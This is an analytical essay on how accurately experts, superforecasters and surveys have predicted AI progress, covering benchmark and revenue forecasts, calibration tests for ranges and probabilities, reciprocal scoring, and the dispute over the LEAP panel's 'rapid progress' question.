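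Anyone who held all four of the superforecasters' figures gave at most a 2.3% chance that all four outcomes would happen, because that chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely outcome. This limit holds however correlated the outcomes are. If they were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 32,000. For the experts' figures, the limit is 8.6% and the chance under independence is about 1 in 500. General improvements in language models probably contributed to all four outcomes, so they count as fewer than four independent surprises.

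The Olympiad result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the question could be scored in 2025 only if AI won early. The three benchmark questions had a fixed date, and on those the superforecasters' average is 12% and the experts' is 30%. All three outcomes fell in the top fifth of the superforecasters' forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, this would happen less than 1% of the time if the benchmarks were independent and 20% of the time if they always moved together. The corresponding figures for the experts are 8% and 44%, so bad luck could much more easily explain their results.

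The institute may have highlighted the AI questions with the worst forecasts, but the forecast on at least one other question was also too low. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that the tournament's forecast of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was already wrong. That forecast must have been too low, because a forecast of a maximum can be proved wrong before its deadline only if the actual figure exceeds it.

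Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 they predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would rise from 6.9% to 52% by 2025. The forecast surprised the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, but progress was even faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in Steinhardt's experiment, and that results on MATH fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Steinhardt nevertheless concluded in *AI forecasting two years in* that experts might forecast accurately with a little training and the right incentives.

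### Climate technology and simple rules

The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

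Taken separately, the AI and climate forecasts look biased in opposite directions. Combining them would hide this, because outcomes would fall at both ends of the forecasts and the ranges might just seem too narrow. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about the same as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

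Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. The evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule was weak, and there was no evidence that they beat the trend rule. Taking a median can't remove an error that forecasters share, such as expecting too little of AI.

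Extending a trend has also worked well for predicting AI's own forecasting ability. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The forecaster Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. The institute extended a straight line through AI systems' past scores on its test, ForecastBench, and projected that they would match the best humans in November 2026. By July 2026 the institute judged that AI had probably already caught up, a few months earlier than the trend line had projected.

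### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI progressing faster than a shared forecast predicted. Several groups made predictions, and the results came years before most of the predicted dates.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the median forecast of experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Murphy and colleagues add that the public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%, and that only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more for that year. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94% in September 2026.

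A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 75% for 2030 can be too low by at most 25 points. The error is easier to see when measured in time, because AI passed the experts' central forecast for 2030 about four years early. When most of a panel's central forecasts are too low on the same question, the main problem is bias. Wider ranges would have expressed more uncertainty, but the typical forecast would still have underestimated the pace of progress.

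The other set of predictions concerned unsolved problems. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, which it ran in December 2024. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the expert panel, reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. Probably only about 80 to 790 people answered that question, because the organizers give most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. That is still enough for a fair picture of the median view.

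A 50% chance of a solution by 2054 does not rule out a much earlier one. If the problem had the same chance of being solved each year, given that it was still unsolved, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply a 4% to 5% chance by the end of 2026. The true figure for the survey could be higher or lower, because it depends heavily on the curve that analysts fit to each person's answers. Adamczewski notes that this fitting requires several judgment calls.

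Medians in these surveys can also change quickly. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by a date 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

In 2025, the expert panel forecast faster progress. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter below 30% and another quarter above 81%. They agreed much more closely about 2027, for which the median was about 10%. The other groups gave similar figures for 2027, and Todd's own estimate was 7%.

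On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that the work is said to have taken up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. Every group had put the chance of such a result by 2027 at about 10%, but there were two before the end of 2026.

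### How much one surprise proves

The solution changes how much a reader should trust the panel relative to other forecasters. It favors a forecaster who had said 50% over the panel, which said 10%, by five to one, because that forecaster gave it five times the probability. By the same reasoning, it favors the panel over anyone who had said 1% by ten to one. A single event can't establish that the panel's 10% forecast was miscalibrated.

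Suppose that before September 2026 a reader thought it equally likely that the panel's 10% forecasts about AI come true 10% of the time, as they should, or 40% of the time. After one such forecast comes true, the odds are four to one that the panel is too slow. That is substantial evidence, but it leaves a one-in-five chance that the panel is well calibrated and was unlucky.

This calculation is fair only if the reader chose the question before knowing the answer. If a panel correctly gives 20 independent developments a 10% chance each, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen, and people will then discuss that one and forget the rest. The Millennium Prize forecast does not look like a choice made in hindsight, because Murphy and colleagues put it in the opening summary of their paper a year earlier. Even so, scoring it before its deadline makes the panel look more prone to underestimating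 progress than it may be, because similar questions can't settle as "no" yet.

The second solution adds less evidence than the first, because whatever made AI able to solve one famous problem in 2026 also made it more likely to solve another. The early result on FrontierMath and the Olympiad gold medal probably have much the same cause. Together, these results are strong evidence that forecasters shared a bias about AI in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of a similar bias in their forecasts on other subjects.

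Experts, superforecasters and the public were all relying on the same history, in which AI had not yet solved any problem of this kind, so their similar figures may have looked more reassuring in 2025 than they should have. Todd had doubted that skill at hard problems with known answers would carry over to new ideas. Anyone who shared that doubt would have been slow to change their forecasts in response to benchmark scores.

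A few people did expect the breakthrough. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Thousands of people make predictions about AI, so someone will have predicted almost any outcome, and one success is weak evidence of skill. It would be stronger evidence if Schmidt had a long record of similar forecasts.

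Forecasts improved as the evidence came in. After AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a mathematician bet in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (May 2026) that progress would not level off soon. The essay predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. This happened within months, but the prediction can't be scored for calibration because the essay gave no probability.

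### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Another group of forecasters did much better on benchmarks over a single year. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to predict how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

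The table's last column shows how many of the respondents' own 80% ranges contained the outcome. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, and a score of 1 is the level of human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
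| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

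On average across the seven questions, 77% of respondents' ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. But only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. The close match could also be luck, because there were only seven outcomes and several were related. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its review, and the reported share of ranges containing that result may still be based on the older figure.

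The main fault in the revenue forecasts was that the central estimate was too low. The median was about half the actual revenue of $30.4 billion, though more than half of the people who gave a range allowed for that much. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, the three companies' total was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

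The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from the previous record of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the earlier forecasts were about 30 points too low and the later ones about 10 points too high, so the errors largely canceled out when the forecasts were combined. The later respondents may also have started from an inflated score, since o3's best result in Epoch AI's own tests was nearer 19%.

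The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Other models available at the time might have done better, in which case the forecast was too low. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) called the respondents bullish because they expected AI to close most of the gap with the best human performance in a year.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

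The low forecast for weapons fits a separate finding that biosecurity experts underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. Most of the experts thought AI would not cross one important threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025. Epoch AI notes that AI Digest respondents correctly doubted that models would invent truly new threats but failed to anticipate that they would give novices meaningful help.

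### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. If a leader said something would happen within six months, it typically took between six and 18 months.

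Todd also scored five forecasts he had made as a member of the expert panel. The time horizon in the table is the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | What had happened | Within his range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | No |
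| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 | On track |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Yes, for 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Probably heading for less | Probably |

Todd counts three of these five forecasts as within his range and two as misses. The panel asks for 25th and 75th percentiles. If those are the ends of his ranges, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three hits out of five, so his number of hits is unremarkable. The misses are more informative, because both forecasts were too slow by a wide margin.

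Two of the three hits were also provisional, because the forecasts were for the end of 2026. Early scoring tends to reveal forecasts that were too slow before those that were too fast, but this made little difference to Todd's results because only two months of the year were left.

Todd's explanation for the misses suggests that his ranges were too narrow as well as too low. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fade, and he often chose a number halfway between the two possibilities. This can be a reasonable central forecast, but it will be wrong in either case, and a range that included both possibilities would have reflected his uncertainty. He also says he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score looks further from success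 than it is. He believes his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

His comparison also partly tests the rest of the panel's forecasts. Most members expected a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. Both forecasts were too low, but neither was far off. One member chose to write about these few questions from a monthly survey, so they aren't enough to judge the panel's full record.

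One of the panel's misses may have come more from bad data than from expecting slow growth. Most members predicted that AI would assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues had told them that the figure for late 2024 was 2%, and later research raised that estimate to about 4.1%. If the two measures are comparable, members overestimated the growth in AI's share of work, expecting it to double when it grew by only about 40%. Giving every forecaster the same outdated figure creates a shared error unrelated to their views of AI.

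Even very bullish forecasters underestimated revenue. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, however, events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, according to an estimate that Todd cites. The scenario described what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median forecast had those events happening later, so falling somewhat behind the scenario is not evidence that they were overconfident.

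### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

A different selection of predictions can make AI forecasters look far too optimistic. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small independent website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had settled, and only one of those had come true. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct one was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had considered very unlikely.

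Todd and the website can both be right. Bold public predictions attract attention because they are extreme, so a list of them will include many that overestimated the pace of progress. A survey's median leaves out the extremes and can more easily underestimate it. The website also marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, although few of the forecasters gave a probability. A failed prediction therefore counts as the same miss whether the forecaster privately considered it 30% likely or was sure of it.

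Metaculus argues in *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* that people comparing track records should ideally choose a scoring method before collecting data. Once the results are known, they can usually find a method that supports the conclusion they prefer. By this standard the AI Digest survey is the strongest of the three recent sources, because it set its questions in advance and Epoch AI reported on all of them. The tournament's organizers also wrote their questions in advance, but the four AI results they averaged are only part of what they scored. Todd chose what to discuss after the outcomes were known, and some of the statements he graded from his earlier writing were never formal forecasts. He did include his own failures, which makes deliberate cherry-picking less likely.

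In all three sources, forecasters underestimated at least some kinds of technical progress. The pattern was weakest in the AI Digest survey, whose respondents were close on most benchmarks and too high on one. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and many of them followed AI closely. The tournament's forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT's release and looked almost three years ahead, so their errors had more time to build up.

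### Shared forecasts that held

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Even Todd, who expected fast progress in AI, wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Murphy and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found only small effects on total employment. They also cite evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, a decline that may not show up in national totals.

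Whether the forecast about growth held depends on what counts as an effect of AI. The economist Jason Furman estimated that AI-related spending on computers, software and data centers accounted for roughly half of U.S. economic growth in the first half of 2025. Forecasters can still claim to have been right if they meant that AI would not yet make the economy much more productive, but not if they meant that growth figures would look the same without AI.

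Many of the tournament's other shared forecasts turned out right, because most of the unlikely events that participants were asked about did not happen. These successes get less attention than the failures, and leaving them out would make the forecasters look less accurate than they were.

These successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. When an event that everyone considered very likely happens, it hardly distinguishes a forecaster who said 99% from one who said 90%. Even ten independent successes in a row favor the first over the second by only about 2.6 to 1, whereas a single failure favors the second by 10 to 1. The lack of a large economic effect is little evidence of whether forecasts of fast or slow AI progress are better, because people on both sides predicted that there would be none.

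Some of the most confident shared forecasts could still turn out wrong. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

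## How can confidence be checked without an outcome?

Forecasters can't build a track record on human extinction, because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. AI that outperforms people at everything would also be a one-off event, and many forecasters place it decades away. Even a known outcome may reveal little about whose forecast was better. Suppose a skeptic gives an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12% chance and a concerned expert gives it 20%. The skeptic has then given survival 99.88% and the expert 80%, so survival would favor the skeptic by only about 1.25 to 1. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

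Some mistakes are visible in advance all the same.

### When ranges do not overlap

In the invented ride-hailing panel that was divided and sure, no two of the five ranges overlap. At most one can contain the true figure, so at least four will miss, whatever happens in 2030. Each person meant their range to have a 50% chance of containing the true figure, but at most 20% of the panel's ranges can contain it.

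The same reasoning works for any survey in which people give ranges for one quantity. For each possible value *v*, let *C*(*v*) be the share of ranges that contain it. The outcome will be one of these values, so:

coverage ≤ largest value of *C*(*v*)

Anyone can find this limit on the day the survey closes by counting how many ranges include each point on the scale.

In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, and asked for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. A range of 0% to 100% was certain to be right. Yet Carlini (2025) found that no possible answer fell within more than half of the respondents' ranges, so at least half of them will be wrong, compared with the tenth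 that respondents' stated confidence implied.

People who rely on the same evidence tend to miss together, so a bad result on one question could be bad luck. But if everyone's 90% ranges are calibrated, the share who miss averages 10% over many questions. Half or more can therefore miss on at most a fifth of the questions, since a higher frequency would push the average above 10%. One such question is only suggestive, especially since Carlini picked it as an illustration. He also reports that the overconfidence was consistent across the survey, which is harder to explain by luck.

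Actual coverage can fall far below the limit. Some respondents gave ranges that ended below 50%, although Carlini thinks a model that already existed when the survey opened could probably have beaten half the competitors. Another model soon ranked in the top 1% on a popular contest site.

The limit applies only if everyone is forecasting the same thing. The question didn't specify which contest, so two people with different contests in mind could give ranges that don't overlap and both be right.

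A similar test works for probabilities. Suppose half of a group gives an event a 95% chance and the other half gives it 5%. Each person expects a Brier score of about 0.05. Whether or not the event happens, the group's average score will be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would get if they all said 50%.

Neither test can detect a mistake that everyone shares. In the agreed-and-sure ride-hailing panel, all five ranges contain 25%, so the upper limit on coverage is 100% and the panel passes. But all five would miss if the true figure were 41%. A panel also passes if its ranges are much too wide. The test for probabilities is weak for existential risk, because the skeptics and the concerned group both think survival is likely.

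### When similar questions get different answers

Researchers can also check whether a group's answers are consistent. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. But the pooled forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The organizers assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups of researchers.

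Contradictions like this make forecasts less accurate whatever happens. Adamczewski found that the median answers for the next 20 years were 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The table compares the summed Brier scores (lower is better) of someone who adopts both numbers and someone who answers 16% to both.

| Within 20 years, machines can do | 30% and 2% | 16% and 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither every task nor every occupation | 0.09 | 0.05 |
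| Every occupation but not every task | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| Both | 1.45 | 1.41 |

The second person does better in every row. The only other possibility is that machines can do every task but not every occupation, which the definitions seem to rule out.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking through examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about what would be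 feasible. If so, part of the gap comes from how people interpreted the questions and isn't a contradiction in their forecasts.

That explanation is less convincing for the gap between the survey's two ways of asking for dates, because both asked about the same milestone. Researchers given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those given fixed years. Grace and colleagues take such effects as a sign that even the average answer may be a poor guide to the truth.

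For very unlikely events, the form of the answer can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post by Yarrow Bouchard, reports the figures from the study of college graduates mentioned earlier. When people answered in percentages, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million. These medians are so far apart that at least one must be far off, which we can tell without waiting until 2100.

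Changes in the forecasts over time are more reliable than the dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the pooled date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. For tasks, even the more cautious way of answering gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both ways combined in 2022. A reader can therefore be fairly sure that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, without knowing which of their dates to believe.

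Coherent answers can still be wrong. Giving both milestones a 0.001% chance avoids the contradiction, and so does giving both a 99.999% chance.

### Does a short-run record carry over?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed partly to test whether forecasters who are accurate about the next three years agree about the next eighty. If they did, their shared view would deserve extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their forecasts of several long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

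The more accurate forecasters did not lean toward either side, so their record can't be used to choose between the skeptics and the concerned. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions. The test was also weak, because many of the settled questions were about subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and because the groups differed little in accuracy, which makes any link between accuracy and concern harder to find. The questions due to be settled in 2030 include some on labor force participation, spending on computer research and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute will then be able to see whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, and whether the best of them hold distinctive views about extinction.

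A forecaster's record on one subject may also not carry over to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions, where extending a trend line works well, and that the future of AI now depends increasingly on politics, economics and culture. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and AI that shifts people's political views. Kokotajlo has said that the propaganda was milder than he feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion. Nardo finds a similar pattern in *AI 2027*, which is roughly on track technically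 but predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, when several of them still compete independently.

Two scenarios from overlapping teams are thin evidence, and neither attached a probability to each claim, so we can't infer much about calibration from their misses. But in every miss, the scenario predicted more political change than occurred, whereas forecasts of benchmarks and revenue have mostly been too low. Adjusting every forecast toward faster change would therefore make the political ones worse. Extinction forecasts require both kinds of judgment, because the risk depends on how capable AI becomes and on how governments and the public respond to early warnings.

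AI forecasters raise the same problem. They now match the best people on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still unclear how quickly this skill declines on unusual ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but would not guess whether the systems had overtaken an average smart person.

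Forecasts about cause and effect are even harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. To get around this, the institute has AI systems forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the forecast with the range of outcomes. This comes close to observing a true probability, which is impossible in the real world. The method assumes that skill at forecasting the game transfers to forecasting real policies, which may not be true.

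AI progress may be another exception. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in September. Some experts deny that AI forecasts are unusually bad, but this miss is a reason not to assume that a system with a good record on elections and prices will forecast AI progress equally well.

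### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasters who will never learn the answer have little reason to work hard at finding it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) proposes supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with tests of how well people predict other forecasters' judgments. The main method is reciprocal scoring, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The organizers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into separate teams, and reward each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and report honestly can best predict that median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

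Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other does not by itself ensure that they do research. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the two low-effort outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer. Karger and colleagues therefore want forecasters with known records.

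They tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, where lower is better.

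| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |
| Scored on accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored by matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Rewarding forecasters for matching superforecasters worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy on central forecasts, and both beat the control group. Rewarding matches did slightly but significantly worse than rewarding accuracy on the full set of percentiles.

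Neither column shows whether people had the right amount of confidence. The second column adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of a person's five percentiles, and this sum is not a proper score. If the temperature is 75 degrees, someone whose percentiles are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets 1,125 penalty points. Someone who answers 80 five times gets only 125, despite claiming to be certain of a wrong number. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring encourages effort, but it did not test calibration.

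A second study applied the method to a question with no observable answer. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many U.S. COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning only very large gatherings, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the single best policy.

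The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September. The two teams had agreed about which policies would work best without ever communicating, yet their pooled forecasts of deaths were far too low.

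The shared-error model explains why reciprocal scoring can't prevent this. In that model, the distance between one forecaster and the other team is:

(truth + common error + private error) − (truth + common error + other team's private error) = private error − other team's private error

Errors that everyone shares cancel out, so the method rewards people only for reducing the mistakes that are theirs alone. A forecaster who noticed a shared error would even lose money by correcting it, unless the other team was likely to notice it too.

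Karger and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and their answer to private information is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%. This works for facts that are hard to find, but not for confidential ones, such as how an unreleased AI model performs. After the second study, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey said the beliefs they reported had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

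*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post that is broadly enthusiastic about the method, adds that the teams could agree merely because they relied on the same paper. Anyone who looked into the effects of COVID-19 policies would soon find the leading paper and could repeat its results. Two teams that did this would match each other, and match later research, without adding any evidence.

The choice of judges matters even more for existential risk. A forecast of 0.12% would score well against a team of skeptics and badly against a team of concerned experts, while a forecast of 20% would do the reverse. Reciprocal scoring can make each camp's forecasts more careful, but it can't determine which camp is right.

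### The dispute over "slow, moderate and rapid" progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a related idea in its question about the pace of AI progress, and the result caused a public dispute. People might still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress had been, so the organizers asked respondents to predict what share of the panel would choose each description that year. The organizers will be able to score those predictions against the panel's votes.

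Their first report and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* both presented the average answer of 23% for "rapid" as a probability. In November 2025 Bouchard objected, comparing the answers to predicted vote shares in an election. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* develops the objection with a numerical example, simplified here. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to do so if it isn't, since some people will always see things differently. The average share they expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is their best answer under the panel's scoring rule because it penalizes squared errors. If the rule penalized absolute errors, their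 best answer would be 20%, the share they think most likely.

The same arithmetic also works in reverse. If this person had answered 23%, their real probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. Someone who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct could also answer 23%, and their real probability would be 23%. Readers can't use the published average to tell these two cases apart.

It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The item, including its descriptions of the three scenarios, was three and a half pages long. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it, and the organizers had described it in two different ways.

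Bouchard also complained that the wording of the scenarios might have led people to raise their expectations, because there was no option for less than "slow" progress. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

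Events since then make a split vote in 2030 more likely. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by the end of November 2026 AI had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. If household robots are still clumsy in 2030, reasonable panelists could choose different scenarios.

The organizers said in their defense that a question is more useful if they can reward accurate answers. Ezra Karger, who had helped to devise reciprocal scoring, gave the example of a stubborn panelist named Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. He argued that asking Bob what his peers will say is more informative than asking for his own opinion. The critics replied that readers cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel when he gives only one number. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance, or from someone who thinks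 the panelists will vote at random.

Both sides are partly right. If the panel were sure to agree on the facts, as volcanologists would about whether a volcano had erupted, the average share someone expected would equal their probability, and the original report would have been right. But the organizers chose this format because they expected people to disagree. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, since each rested on several pieces of evidence. The critics accepted that it did not undermine the report as a whole, but pointed out that this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general, and the one many readers cared about most.

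In December 2025 the organizers corrected the report. Their announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The critics suggested also asking each person for their own probability, and then for scorable predictions about the panel.

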